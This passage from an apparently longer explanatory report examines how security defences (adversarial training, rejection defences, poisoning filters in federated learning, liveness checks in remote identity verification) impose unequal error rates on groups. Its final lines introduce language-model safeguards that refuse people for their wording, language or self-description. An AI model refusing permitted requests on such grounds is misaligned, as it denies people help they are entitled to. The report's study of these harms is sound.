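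Small companies can apply for the Red Team tier, but new ones will struggle. A testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar credential must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two testers with certificates in offensive security. It also needs public information about its services and evidence of recent work, such as a client reference. These are sensible ways to keep out criminals with newly registered companies, but they also exclude honest testers whose companies are just as new.

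Firms too small to employ security staff usually depend on outside help, and the rules make that harder to arrange. Approval normally covers only work on an organisation's own systems. A consultant who wants to use the models for clients needs a second approval for each service, which takes about a week. The clients are not allowed to use the models themselves.

Verified access also has a drawback that running an open model avoids. Anthropic normally keeps data from everyone in the programme to check for misuse, although some organisations are exempt. It is developing a system that would let eligible organisations store the data themselves. Until that is widely available, a company investigating a break-in may have to send an outside provider the kind of logs, and perhaps stolen passwords, that Hugging Face was glad to keep on its own machines. Anthropic also warns approved users that its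 safeguards may still block some of the work their tier allows.

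## Whether training a model to resist attacks costs some groups more

Anthropic and OpenAI choose which organisations get their strongest models. Adversarial training, the most widely used way of making a classifier robust, can also protect some people better than others, although nobody chooses which people. The difference comes from what the training minimises.

### What adversarial training minimises

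A developer using adversarial training looks for the model f that solves

min_f E[ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(f(x + δ), y) ]

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out:

- x is the input, δ the attacker's change and y the right answer, so f(x + δ) is the model's answer under attack.
- L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse.
- "max" means that the attacker picks the most damaging change within the perturbation budget ε. Finding the exact maximum for a neural network is impractical, so developers usually approximate it in repeated small steps (projected gradient descent), trimming any change that exceeds the budget.
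- E is the average of these worst losses over all the examples.
- "min" means that the developer adjusts the model to make that average as small as possible.

Training minimizes the average loss across all inputs, regardless of group. If an adjustment prevents errors for two people in one group but causes an error for one person in another, the average loss will usually fall and the adjustment will be kept. Training also sets the same limit on how much an attacker can change each input, even though some inputs are much easier to confuse than others.

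### An example with two groups

Suppose a model uses a single number to sort people into two equally common groups. In each group, the numbers follow a bell curve. The compact group's curve is centred at −2 with a standard deviation of 1, and the spread-out group's is centred at +2 with a standard deviation of 2. The model assigns everyone below some boundary to the compact group and everyone above it to the spread-out group.

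Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, derived formulas for the best boundary in this kind of problem. With ordinary training, it falls at about −0.34. If an attacker can shift anyone's number by up to 1, the boundary with the fewest errors under attack is about 0.24. The errors work out as follows:

| Boundary | Ordinary error, compact group | Ordinary error, spread-out group | Error under attack, compact group | Error under attack, spread-out group |
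|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.34 (ordinary training) | 4.8% | 12.1% | 25.5% | 25.1% |
| 0.24 (robust training) | 1.3% | 18.9% | 10.8% | 35.2% |

Robust training makes the spread-out group worse off whether or not anyone attacks, and only the compact group benefits. Average error under attack still falls, from 25.3% to 23.0%, so a developer who checked only the average would think the training had worked.

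The boundary moves because the attacker pushes everyone towards the other group, which in effect moves the two centres to −1 and +1. At the old boundary there are now about twice as many members of the compact group as of the spread-out group, so moving the boundary slightly to the right prevents about two errors in the compact group for each one it adds in the spread-out group. The benefit shrinks as the boundary moves, and at 0.24 there is nothing more to gain. A larger attack budget moves the boundary further. With a budget of 0.5 instead of 1, the spread-out group's ordinary error would rise only to 14.9%.

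### Cats and cars

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, proved a more general version of this result, for two equally common groups described by many numbers. They first noticed the pattern in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, such as cats, ships and cars. Every class has the same number of pictures, so rarity did not put any class at a disadvantage.

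They trained one model normally and another on attacked pictures, with a budget of 8/255 of the brightness range for each pixel. Attacks within that budget fooled the ordinary model every time. The table shows how adversarial training changed the error rates of the two hardest and two easiest classes:

| Class | Ordinary error, before and after | Error under attack, before and after |
|---|---|---|
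| Cat | 11.3% → 34.8% | 100% → 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% → 26.9% | 100% → 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% → 6.4% | 100% → 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% → 6.1% | 100% → 34.3% |

Cars gained 65.7 points of protection and lost 4.3 points of ordinary accuracy, while cats gained only 17.3 points of protection and lost 23.5 points of ordinary accuracy. Cats still became somewhat harder to attack, unlike the spread-out group in the example. Xu and colleagues saw similar gaps with another type of network, photographs of house numbers, a different measure of the attacker's budget and a different defence.

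In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) checked how general the problem was. They wrote down most of their plan before running the main experiments, so they are less likely to have selected convenient results. Ordinary models also did worse on some classes, and adversarial training widened the gap. On unattacked CIFAR-10 images, the worst class fell from about 9 points below the average to about 30 points below it.

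Different models tended to do badly on the same classes, and changing the training settings made little difference. Benz and colleagues therefore suspected that the cause lay in the data. A model confuses cats with dogs because they look alike, and a small change to an image is enough to make the model mistake one for the other. This fits the two-group example, where the group with more members near the boundary stood to lose more.

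### When one group is smaller

The groups in these studies were the same size. *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) studied groups that are equally spread out but unequal in size. It found that robust training makes the model less accurate on both groups, because the model can no longer rely on clues that an attacker could reverse. Robust training also shifts errors onto the smaller group.

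In one example, a model has 4 strong clues and 48 weak ones. The attacker can change each clue enough to reverse a weak one but not a strong one. One group is about seven times as large as the other. The ordinary model combines all the clues and misclassifies less than 0.1% of each group. The robust model uses only the strong clues. Even when nobody attacks, it misclassifies 50% of the smaller group, but still less than 0.1% of the larger one.

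Most of that harm comes from the difference in size between the groups. If they were the same size, the same formulas would give an ordinary error of 2.3% for each. The robust model has to allow for an attack that removes three quarters of each strong clue, which leaves so little evidence that the best guess in a doubtful case is usually the larger group.

In medicine, if the smaller group were patients with a disease and the larger group were healthy people, the robust model would miss half the patients even though its overall accuracy was very high.

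The calculation assumes that the data follow bell curves. When extreme values are more common, Hu and colleagues found that robustness still lowers accuracy, but imbalance affects the gap in a fundamentally different way. A developer therefore can't use group sizes alone to predict which group will lose more accuracy.

### Do the gaps affect groups of people?

In most of these experiments, the groups are also the answers the model chooses between, such as "cat" and "dog", and mistaking one for the other hurts nobody. Black and white benefits claimants are different, because each group includes both genuine claimants and fraudsters. A model could therefore be worse at recognising fraud than honesty and still treat the two groups alike. Xu and colleagues warned that a robust face-identification system might protect some ethnic communities better than others, but they tested only pictures of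 objects, animals and house numbers.

The objection fails for some systems. A face-recognition model treats each person as a class, so a gap between classes is a gap between people. Someone who resembles many others in the database could, like the cats, be in a weaker class. In a model that detects disease, the weaker class could be the people who have it.

Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, looked directly for gaps between groups of people. For each photograph, they estimated the smallest change that would alter the model's answer. They then compared how many members of each group were safe from changes of a given size:

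share of group P that is safe at size τ = (members of P whom the model classifies correctly and whose distance from the boundary exceeds τ) ÷ (all members of P)

Nanda and colleagues applied this to UTKFace, a collection of face photographs labelled by age, race and gender, using models that guessed a person's age group. In all the models they tested, photographs of Black people tended to need smaller changes than other people's to alter the model's guess, while photographs of Asian people tended to need larger ones. The size of the gap varied from model to model. They used two attacks to estimate how large a change was needed, and the two agreed in 94% of 755 comparisons on whether a group was more or less robust than the rest. They considered guessing age from faces a flawed task and used it only to demonstrate the problem.

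Some of the models were already unequally robust after training on a general collection of images, and the inequality could persist after further training on faces. A company that adapts a ready-made model could therefore inherit a weakness it didn't create.

However, Nanda and colleagues tested models with ordinary training. Their results show that some groups of people can be easier to attack from the start, which could put those groups in a similar position to the cats. The results don't show that adversarial training would widen the gap.

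More direct evidence comes from Adult Income, a set of US census records that researchers use to test whether models treat men and women alike. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (Rivas and Frank, 2026) cites a 2021 paper by Sooksatra and Rivas, which found that adversarial training could increase unfairness on this data. Sooksatra and Rivas measured unfairness by comparing how often a model was right and wrong about members of different groups. There is still much less evidence about groups of people than about classes of pictures, although Richards and colleagues have compared how defences affect different speakers of voice commands.

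### Remedies and what they cost

A developer can count errors on a class with low accuracy more heavily, which is called reweighting. After each pass through the training data, Benz and colleagues raised the weight of every class with below-average accuracy and lowered the weights of the rest. Under attack, accuracy on the worst class rose from more than 30 points below the average to about 15 points below.

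Much of this came from making other classes worse. Average accuracy under attack fell from 48.8% to 40.2%, while accuracy on cats rose by only about 7 points, so the other nine classes must have lost about 10 points each on average. Benz and colleagues also tried giving cats 100 times the weight of any other class in an ordinary model. This raised accuracy on cats from 83.7% to 97.0% but lowered overall accuracy from 92.9% to 60.9%.

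Xu and colleagues got better results by treating two kinds of failure separately. Some pictures fool the model without any attack, while others are classified correctly but lie so close to the boundary that a small change is enough. Their method measures both kinds for each class and gives more weight to whichever is too far above the average. They also tried giving weaker classes a larger budget in training, up to twice the budget used in the test, so that the model had to leave more room around them. On CIFAR-10, the results were:

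| Training | Average ordinary error | Average error under attack | Worst class's error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 15.5% | 56.4% | 82.7% |
| Reweighting | 16.0% | 57.6% | 73.3% |
| Per-class budgets | 16.9% | 51.9% | 75.5% |
| Both | 17.0% | 52.7% | 69.5% |

On CIFAR-10, using both remedies cut the worst class's error under attack by 13 points and raised average ordinary error by only 1.5 points. On the house-number images, the same combination reduced average ordinary error as well. These are good results, but attacks on the worst CIFAR-10 class still succeeded more than two-thirds of the time.

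Worst-class training changes the goal itself. Instead of minimising the average over everyone, the developer minimises the loss of whichever class k is doing worst:

min_f max_k E[ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(f(x + δ), y) | y = k ]

In the two-group example, the corresponding rule would choose the boundary that minimizes the higher of the two groups' error rates under attack. That boundary is −0.33, where both groups have an error rate of 25.2% under attack. Ordinary training put the boundary in almost exactly the same place. This is partly a coincidence of the numbers chosen, but the spread-out group would do about as well if the developer ignored attacks altogether. The compact group does worse than it would with standard robust training, where its error rate under attack would be only 10.8%.

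Some newer remedies appear to sacrifice less average accuracy. In *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) changed the answers that the model learns from. A "soft label" trains the model to treat a picture as, for example, 80% likely to show a cat, rather than certain to show one. They used firmer labels for hard classes and softer ones for easy classes. Accuracy under attack rose from 24.2% to 30.2% for one of the two hardest classes and from 30.9% to 39.1% for the other, while the average stayed at about 52%.

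Compared with standard adversarial training, the method in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) also greatly improved robustness for cats and deer and slightly reduced it for some of the stronger classes. But Medi, Jung and Keuper (2024) point out that recent work on fairness has concentrated on attacked images and neglected accuracy on unaltered ones. Most people who use a system or are assessed by it are not attacking it, so a remedy could equalise protection against attacks and still leave some groups with more errors in ordinary use.

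### Enforcing fairness can weaken robustness

Tran and colleagues trained models to make equally many ordinary errors on each group by penalizing differences between each group's loss and the overall loss. They found that these models were easier to attack.

In the two-group example, the groups have equal ordinary error rates, at 9.1%, when the boundary is at −0.67. Equalising these errors therefore moves the boundary left, towards the compact group, while robust training moves it right. At −0.67, the average error under attack is 28.6%, compared with 25.3% for ordinary training and 23.0% for robust training. Equalising ordinary errors would also create a new gap in security, because the error rate under attack would be 36.9% for the compact group and 20.2% for the spread-out one.

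Tran and colleagues found the same tension in neural networks that classified faces by ethnicity, another task with serious ethical problems, as they acknowledged. Enforcing fairness made the networks' errors on unaltered photographs more equal but also more common. It also moved the average photograph closer to the decision boundary. Small changes to the photographs then fooled the fair networks up to 9% more often than the ordinary ones.

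Tran and colleagues reduced the conflict between fairness and robustness by capping the loss at 1, which limits how much any one example counts. With the usual loss functions, a person far on the wrong side of the boundary has a very large loss, and reducing it can move the boundary closer to people whom the model had classified safely. With the cap, the fair models became more robust, though some conflict remained.

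A more hopeful result came in 2025, when Chai, Jang and colleagues showed in *On the Alignment between Fairness and Accuracy* that making a model's accuracy robust can also help make its fairness robust, and vice versa. This need not contradict Tran and colleagues, who used a different definition of fairness, namely equal errors across groups on unaltered inputs. Chai and colleagues asked whether an attacker could make a model treat groups less equally than before, and a model could resist that kind of attack while keeping whatever inequality it started with.

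### Results from 2026

In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) audited 22 publicly available robust models, scoring each class by the size of change that a model could provably withstand. Cats had the lowest score in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 models and dogs in the other four, so the pattern that Xu and colleagues reported in 2020 has persisted despite several years of new training methods.

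Shah and colleagues also found that more robust models tended to have larger gaps between their best and worst classes, which they see as evidence that robustness conflicts with fairness. But across the audit, the more robust models generally had smaller gaps relative to their scores, so whether they count as less fair depends on whether one compares differences or ratios. One weak model had an average score of 0.105 and a gap of 0.111, while the model with the highest average, 0.526, had a gap of 0.319. The best class scored more than three times as high as the worst in the weak model, but only about twice as high in the strong one. Cats in the strong model were also much safer than any class in the weak one.

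Two of the five models trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of images, scored zero on at least one class despite positive averages. A picture scores zero whenever the model gets it wrong without any attack, so these models may have hardly recognised those classes even before an attack. An average score would have hidden the problem, whether it was poor recognition or weakness to attack.

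Rivas and Frank ran their own experiment using data on men and women from the Adult Income dataset. They trained models to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, without including sex as an input. The attacker could alter six numbers, including a person's age, working hours and capital gains. Rivas and Frank compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with a parity budget, which limits the gap between men's and women's average predicted probabilities of being high earners. The limit was about 12 percentage points at the main setting they tested. It applies to probabilities, so the gap in the model's final yes-or-no predictions can be larger or smaller.

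For the simpler of their two models, the averages over three runs were:

| Training | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack | Men's lead in share predicted to be high earners | Men's lead in share of actual high earners recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.5% | 64.1% | 19.0 points | 12.2 points |
| Adversarial | 74.0% | 71.9% | 18.5 points | 17.3 points |
| Adversarial with parity budget | 69.1% | 67.3% | 9.1 points | −3.0 points |

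Accuracy here is the average of the model's accuracy on high earners and its accuracy on everyone else. Both gaps were measured on data that nobody had attacked.

Adversarial training left the first gap almost unchanged. As Chai and colleagues would expect, it limited how much an attack could widen the gap. An attack added 4.9 points to the ordinary model's gap but only 0.7 to the robust model's. The parity budget then cut the gap roughly in half and lowered accuracy by about five points. A small neural network gave similar results, with a gap of 18.3 points after adversarial training and 10.0 with the parity budget.

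The last column is less reassuring about adversarial training. The models recognised high-earning men more often than high-earning women, and adversarial training went with a wider gap, by about five points in the simpler model but less than one in the neural network. Results varied by more than four points between runs, so this is only weak evidence that adversarial training hurt women. Still, a developer who checked only the first gap might miss a harm of this kind.

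The parity budget helped women less than the smaller gap suggests. In the simpler model, the share of men predicted to be high earners fell by 8.4 percentage points, while the share of women rose by 0.9. If a lender used the model to approve loans, most of the extra equality would come from refusing more men. More men than women in the data earned over $50,000, so even a perfectly accurate model would have shown some gap.

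Tightening the budget further reduced the first gap under attack to 0.25 points. But accuracy under attack fell to 59.0%, worse than with ordinary training, and the model now recognised high-earning women 20 points more often than high-earning men. Rivas and Frank proved that giving two groups the same share of positive predictions does not limit the gap in how often the model recognises deserving people in each group, in either direction. A developer has to decide which of these gaps matters more.

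The experiment used one old dataset and a fairly mild attack during training. Rivas and Frank also did not test a parity budget without adversarial training, so their results can't show whether making the model robust made equality harder to achieve.

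## Whether people who differ from the norm are treated as attacks

Adversarial training tries to make a model answer correctly under attack, while a rejection defence withholds an answer when an input looks like an attack. Designers can't list every possible attack, so many rejection defences learn what normal inputs look like and reject whatever differs too much. They may also reject an honest person with an unusual voice or face, because they can't distinguish that difference from one caused by an attack.

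### A thousand attackers in a million people

Suppose a million people go through an identity check, and 1,000 of them are attackers. The check catches 95% of the attackers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

attackers caught = 1,000 × 0.95 = 950

innocent people flagged = 999,000 × 0.01 = 9,990

The check flags more than ten innocent people for every attacker it catches, so a flagged person has less than a 9% chance of being an attacker. Catching the other 50 attackers would hardly change this. The false-alarm rate matters far more, because innocent people far outnumber attackers.

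Now suppose that 50,000 of the honest people belong to a group with a false-alarm rate of 3%. The check flags 1,500 of them instead of 500. The group makes up 5% of honest people but accounts for 14% of the false alarms. The overall rate rises only from 1% to 1.1%, so an operator who watches the average might not notice.

People also face such checks repeatedly. If errors were independent, someone checked monthly would have an 11% chance of at least one false alarm in a year at the 1% rate, and a 31% chance at the 3% rate. But errors are probably not independent. If the cause is lasting, such as an accent or a scar, the check might reject a few members of the group nearly every time and the rest hardly ever.

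### How a small difference triples the false alarms

A simple rejection defence might reduce each input to one number. Suppose most people's numbers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the defence rejects anything more than 2.58 from the centre. It then rejects 1% of their honest inputs. A small group whose curve has the same shape but sits 0.7 higher has a false-alarm rate of about 3.1%. Most of the group's numbers still fall within the accepted range, and the extra false alarms come from the upper end of its curve.

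Loosening the limit to 3.29 would cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1% for the majority and about 0.5% for the small group. More attacks would get through, however, and the small group's rate would now be nearly five times the majority's.

The limits are centred on the majority because the majority supplied most of the data. If both groups had supplied equal amounts, the centre would lie halfway between them, and each would have a false-alarm rate of about 1.5%, which is slightly higher than the majority's current rate. More data from the minority would therefore close the gap in this example, but real defences use many numbers, and more data doesn't always help them in the same way.

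### Voice commands in different accents

Richards and Matuszek (2023), in *Machine Learning Security as a Source of Unfairness in Human-Robot Interaction*, imagine a factory robot that follows spoken commands such as "pause". They expected that a defence based on distance from the training data would reject kinds of people missing from that data. A worker could be hurt if the robot treated "pause" as an attack and kept moving.

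Richards, Raff and Matuszek (2023), in *Measuring Equality in Machine Learning Security Defenses*, tested how several defences affect different speakers. They used two collections of recordings:

- AudioMNIST has 60 people saying the digits 0 to 9. Most are men in their twenties with German accents. Each person's recordings appear in both the training and the test data, as they might if a company trained a system for known staff.
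- Common Voice Clips has about 30,000 recordings of 13 English words, from volunteers who stated their own age, gender and accent. Men made 71% of the training recordings and women 25%. The test data include 14 combinations of age, gender and accent that never appear in the training data.

For defences meant to keep a model's answers correct under attack, the researchers plotted each group's accuracy as the attacker's budget grew and calculated the area under each curve. They called the largest difference in area between groups "defence parity", although a larger number means less equal protection.

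For rejection defences, they used only honest commands. They measured the share of each group's commands that the defence rejected at every threshold α from 0.001 to 1:

false-rejection score of group s = ∫ (share of s's honest commands rejected at α) dα

The score is roughly the group's average rejection rate across all the settings. The gap is the difference between the highest and lowest scores.

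Adversarial training had mixed results. Richards and colleagues trained 40 models on each dataset, with different combinations of defences. Adversarial training was associated with smaller gaps between accents and between age groups on AudioMNIST, but with larger gaps for accent, gender and especially age on Common Voice Clips. The researchers suggest that adversarial training may help every group only when the system's users resemble the people in the training data.

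These are correlations between models, so they are weaker evidence than comparing the same model with and without the defence. The researchers had to discard 15 of the AudioMNIST models, which had undergone heavy adversarial training and ended up guessing at random. They also discarded six models from the other collection.

The results for batch normalisation, a step that rescales the numbers passing through a network, were a clearer warning. Other researchers had recommended removing it to improve robustness. On AudioMNIST, models without it averaged 94% accuracy on genuine commands, compared with 60% for models with it. But models without it also had larger gaps between groups on both datasets.

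The researchers then compared two rejection defences. Neural rejection adds a second classifier that becomes less confident as an input moves away from the training data, and rejects the input when confidence is too low. Randomised smoothing adds different random noise to many copies of a recording, runs the model on each copy and takes a vote. It declines to answer if the vote is too close. On Common Voice Clips, the gaps were:

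| Defence | Gender | Age | Accent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural rejection | 0.014 | 0.101 | 0.273 |
| Randomised smoothing, largest gap | 0.069 | 0.119 | 0.178 |
| Randomised smoothing, smallest gap | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.003 |

An accent gap of 0.273 means that, averaged over the thresholds, neural rejection turned away about 27 more commands per hundred from the worst-treated accent group than from the best-treated one. Some of those thresholds are stricter than anyone would use, so the gap in a working product could be quite different.

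With smoothing, the gaps shrank as the number of noisy copies rose from 10 to 10,000. Extra copies help settle close votes, just as a larger sample makes an opinion poll more reliable. With 1,000 copies, the gaps for gender, age and accent were already smaller than with neural rejection. The drawback is that the model has to run once for each copy, although the runs can happen at the same time.

The gap may be small only because heavily sampled smoothing rejected hardly anyone. Its overall score fell as low as 0.001, compared with 0.337 for neural rejection, and a defence that accepted every input would have no gap at all. A low rejection rate need not mean a weak defence, since smoothing doesn't depend on rejection but adds noise meant to drown out the attacker's changes. But Richards and colleagues did not measure how many attacks either defence stopped, so their results can't show which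 one better balances security and equality.

The study also suggests that having less training data only partly explains why minorities fare worse. With smoothing, accents that had more training recordings tended to have fewer false rejections (a correlation of −0.652). With neural rejection, the correlation was only −0.044, so collecting more recordings from an accent group with many false rejections might not have helped. Accent gaps under neural rejection also appeared on AudioMNIST, where every speaker was in the training data. Neural rejection probably depends on where the network places a voice relative to all the others, and the number of recordings is only one influence on that placement.

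### Filtering out poisoned data, and honest data with it

Developers can also reject unusual data before or during training to protect a model from poisoning. Suppose a developer has 10,000 recordings, 200 of them in a rare accent, and discards any that fall more than 2.58 standard deviations from the average of the ordinary recordings. If both groups follow bell curves of the same width, with averages two standard deviations apart, the filter removes about 1% of the ordinary recordings and 28% of the rare ones. That leaves the model about 144 examples of the rare accent, and it may treat speakers with that accent as even more unusual when they use the product.

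A similar problem arises in federated learning, which trains a shared model without gathering everyone's data in one place. Each participant, such as a phone or a hospital, trains the model on its own data and sends a server the proposed change, called an update. The server normally averages the updates, so one attacker can distort the result by sending an extreme update.

*Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (2024) describes several robust alternatives to the average. The median takes the middle value for each number across the updates. A trimmed mean discards a fixed share of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Krum selects the update that lies closest to others.

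Suppose ten phones each send one number. Seven send 1. Two send 4 because they belong to speakers of a minority dialect, whose data require a bigger change. The tenth belongs to an attacker and sends 20.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Average of the nine honest phones | 1.67 |
| Average of all ten | 3.50 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping one value from each end | 1.75 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping three from each end | 1.00 |
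| Median | 1.00 |
| Krum | 1.00 |

If the trimmed mean is set for one attacker, which is the correct number, its result comes close to the honest average. If it is set for three, it discards both dialect speakers, and the result is the same as if they had never taken part. The median and Krum also exclude them. A more cautious defence can therefore harm the minority more, even when the number of attackers stays the same.

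*A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) describes a study by Touat and colleagues, who showed that standard robust methods can filter out honest participants with statistically rare data, particularly from minority groups. *Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness* (2023) traces the problem to methods that measure the distance between updates, which assume that every participant's data come from the same distribution. It concludes that these methods are unsuitable when participants' data differ.

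Trying to make a model fairer can cause honest participants to look more suspicious. One approach, q-fair learning, gives more weight to participants for whom the model works badly. It multiplies each update by F^q, where F is the model's loss on that participant's data and q sets how strongly to favour the worst-off. With q = 2, if one participant's loss is three times another's, their update is multiplied by a factor nine times as large. *FUSE* (2026) points out that the server can't distinguish these legitimately enlarged updates from an attacker's by size alone.

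Attackers can also avoid looking unusual. In the ten-phone example, an attacker who wanted the model to fail dialect speakers could send 1, which none of the robust rules would remove. *Fairis* (2026) describes attacks of this kind, which make the model less fair while keeping its overall accuracy close to normal. Against such an attack, a rule based on distance could discard the honest minority and keep the attacker.

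Both papers propose judging updates by more than distance. *Fairis* weights each update by a fairness score, while *FUSE* uses a small set of trusted, labelled data to check whether an update has the structure an honest one would have. *FedTilt* (2025) changes the training objective instead, and reports better results than earlier methods that aimed at fairness, robustness or both. These approaches could prevent many honest outliers from being treated as attacks. But somebody has to choose the fairness measure or collect the trusted data, and a trusted set with no dialect speakers in it may be little help to the two phones in the example.

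### Identity checks on nearly 4,000 people

Remote identity checks show what happens to people using finished products. The user typically photographs an identity document and takes a selfie. The software checks whether the document is genuine, compares its photo with the selfie, and runs a liveness check, which is meant to distinguish a live person from a photograph, video or mask.

The US General Services Administration (GSA) runs Login.gov, which more than 100 million people use to sign in to government services, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* (2024). Earlier GSA tests found that major face-matching products falsely rejected African Americans at "disproportionately high" rates, according to FedScoop's *GSA tests find facial matching tech has ‘disproportionately high’ false rejection rates*.

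GSA then recruited people across the United States for a larger study. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) reports results for 3,991 people who tried five commercial products, using their own phones and documents. The participants did not learn whether they had passed. The researchers resampled the participants 1,000 times to calculate a margin for each product within which a group's error rate might differ from the average by chance. They called a product inequitable if any group fell outside its margin.

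| Product (code name) | Genuine people rejected | Margin | Groups outside the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | ±4.5 points | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | ±7.9 points | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | ±4.9 points | Asian American and Pacific Islander people, rejected less |
| Dingo | 15.8% | ±5.5 points | Black people and people with darker skin, rejected more |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | ±8.2 points | None |

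Hedgehog shows why equal error rates aren't enough, since it rejected more than half of the people who tried it. Even Marmot would reject about 105,000 honest people in the million-person example.

The margin would have allowed Badger to reject a group seven points more often than average without counting as inequitable. Fatima and colleagues note that three products besides Dingo came close to their upper limits for people with darker skin, and the study included only 576 such people. The results also exclude people who gave up partway, who may have found the technology hardest to use.

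The study can't show how many people the software rejected as suspected fraudsters, because a rejection could also come from a blurred document, a failed face match or the liveness check. Document checks may account for many of the rejections. When the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested seven document checkers in 2025, only one met the security target and only one, from a different vendor, met the convenience target, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. GSA said further analysis would examine which step produced the most false rejections and whether people with newer or more expensive phones did better.

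### Older users, dim rooms and the wrong phone

DHS has tested liveness checks separately, which gives a better measure of how often software mistakes a real face for a fake. In one test with 661 volunteers, six "active" products, which ask the user for an action such as blinking or turning their head, rejected between 3.5% and 58.6% of genuine attempts. Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation* reports that older people had significantly more false rejections in 10 of 12 combinations tested. There was no consistent gap by gender, race or skin tone. Older people are not a small minority, so rarity may not be the main cause. Some may have had more trouble following instructions on a phone.

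Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, tested nine commercial "passive" products, which analyse an ordinary selfie. The vendors had set them to reject 1% of genuine users. The study used 634 volunteers and three phone models, and counted a product as acceptable if it stayed below 3% on all three phones:

| Conditions | Acceptable products | Estimated false-alarm rate of a typical product |
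|---|---|---|
| Office light, with staff guiding the user | 7 of 9 | 1.4% |
| Similar brightness, with an app taking the picture automatically | 4 of 9 | 2.8% |
| Dim light, with staff guiding the user | 1 of 9 | 5.4% |

One product rejected almost nobody in office light. In dim light, it rejected 66% of people photographed with an iPhone 14 but 4% of those photographed with a Samsung Galaxy S22. Across the study, the choice of phone mattered almost as much as the choice of vendor. A person applying for benefits at night could therefore be mistaken for an attacker because of dim lighting or their phone's camera.

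Howard and colleagues measured the volunteers' skin tone and asked for their age, race and gender, but reported no error rates by group. Darker skin reflects less light, so dim rooms might widen a racial gap, though these results can't confirm it. The paper also warns that an operator facing too many complaints may loosen a fragile product's settings, which lets more attacks through even in good light.

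Newer tests suggest that a vendor can keep both kinds of error low, though few do. *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* (Biometric Update) reports that eight of 12 passive products in DHS tests met the limit for false alarms, but only one of those also met the limit for missed attacks. That product, from Paravision, rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users and missed 1.7% of attacks. *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* (Kimery, 2026) reports that DHS is now extending its tests to deepfakes and AI-generated documents. This may push vendors towards stricter settings, in which case error rates from today's tests may understate how many genuine users their products reject.

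### Missing faces and badly placed thresholds

A laboratory experiment gives the clearest evidence that leaving a group out of the training data can make its members look like attacks. Ntung, Tuyisenge and Ndibwile (2026), in *Architectural Bias in Face Presentation Attack Detection*, trained liveness detectors on African and East Asian faces and then tested them on Central Asian faces as well. These are the shares of genuine images that each detector rejected:

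| Detector | African | East Asian | Central Asian (not in training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, an older type of network | 0.38% | 0.18% | 10.44% |
| DeiT-S, a newer type | 0.73% | 0.47% | 2.89% |

ResNet18 rejected about one in ten genuine images of Central Asian people as fakes. The newer network made this error less often without any Central Asian training data, but it still rejected genuine images from that group several times as often as those from the others. Ntung and colleagues used one dataset, and they couldn't separate the effect of the network's design from that of its earlier training on general images.

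The choice of threshold caused some of the gap. ResNet18 missed none of the attacks in the Central Asian test. At a different threshold, it would have rejected about 1.9% of genuine images and missed about 1.9% of attacks. A developer could have removed most of the false alarms without retraining the model, by accepting a few missed attacks. But finding that threshold requires test images from the group, so somebody first has to notice that the group is missing from the data.

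Another option is to set a separate threshold for each group. An earlier system by the same three researchers did this and also adjusted image contrast by ethnicity. It cut the accuracy gap between African and East Asian faces from 3.07 percentage points to 0.75. In ordinary use, however, each person would have to state their ethnicity, or the software would have to estimate it, before their face could be checked. An attacker might also try to pass as a member of the group with the most lenient threshold.

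Separate thresholds also require a choice between two kinds of equality. In face matching, a single threshold can make false matches more likely for some groups. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) found that one system's false-match rate on real photographs was 8.7 times as high for the worst-affected ethnic group, Indian faces, as for the least affected, White faces. For seven openly available systems, the ratio was between 2.8 and 3.6. A stricter threshold for Indian faces would protect Indian people better against impersonation but also wrongly reject more of them. *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, 2026) reports research showing that no single measure of fairness can reliably settle such cases.

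Small tests can miss these gaps. When New Zealand's government tested its own identity service with 148 volunteers, the liveness check rejected none of them, according to the Department of Internal Affairs' *Identity Check Bias Evaluation Test Report*. If each volunteer counts as one attempt, that result is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 2%. For a group of 30 volunteers with no errors, the true rate could be as high as 10%.

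Better data and thresholds also don't help people who can't use the software. Brown (2026) points out in *A biometric system can be accurate and still fail an accessibility test* that a highly accurate system can still shut out people who can't provide a usable sample or recover on their own after a failure. A blind person who can't line up a selfie may never reach the stage where anyone counts errors. They need another way to prove who they are, such as an appointment with a member of staff, and so does anyone whose face the software keeps mistaking for a mask.

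## Whom the safeguards of language models refuse and whom they fail to protect

A language model's safeguards can turn people away because of the words they use, the language they write in or what they have said about themselves, much as an identity check can reject someone for an unusual face. The safeguards also let some harmful requests through, and the people hurt may never have used the model.

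### How safeguards work and fail

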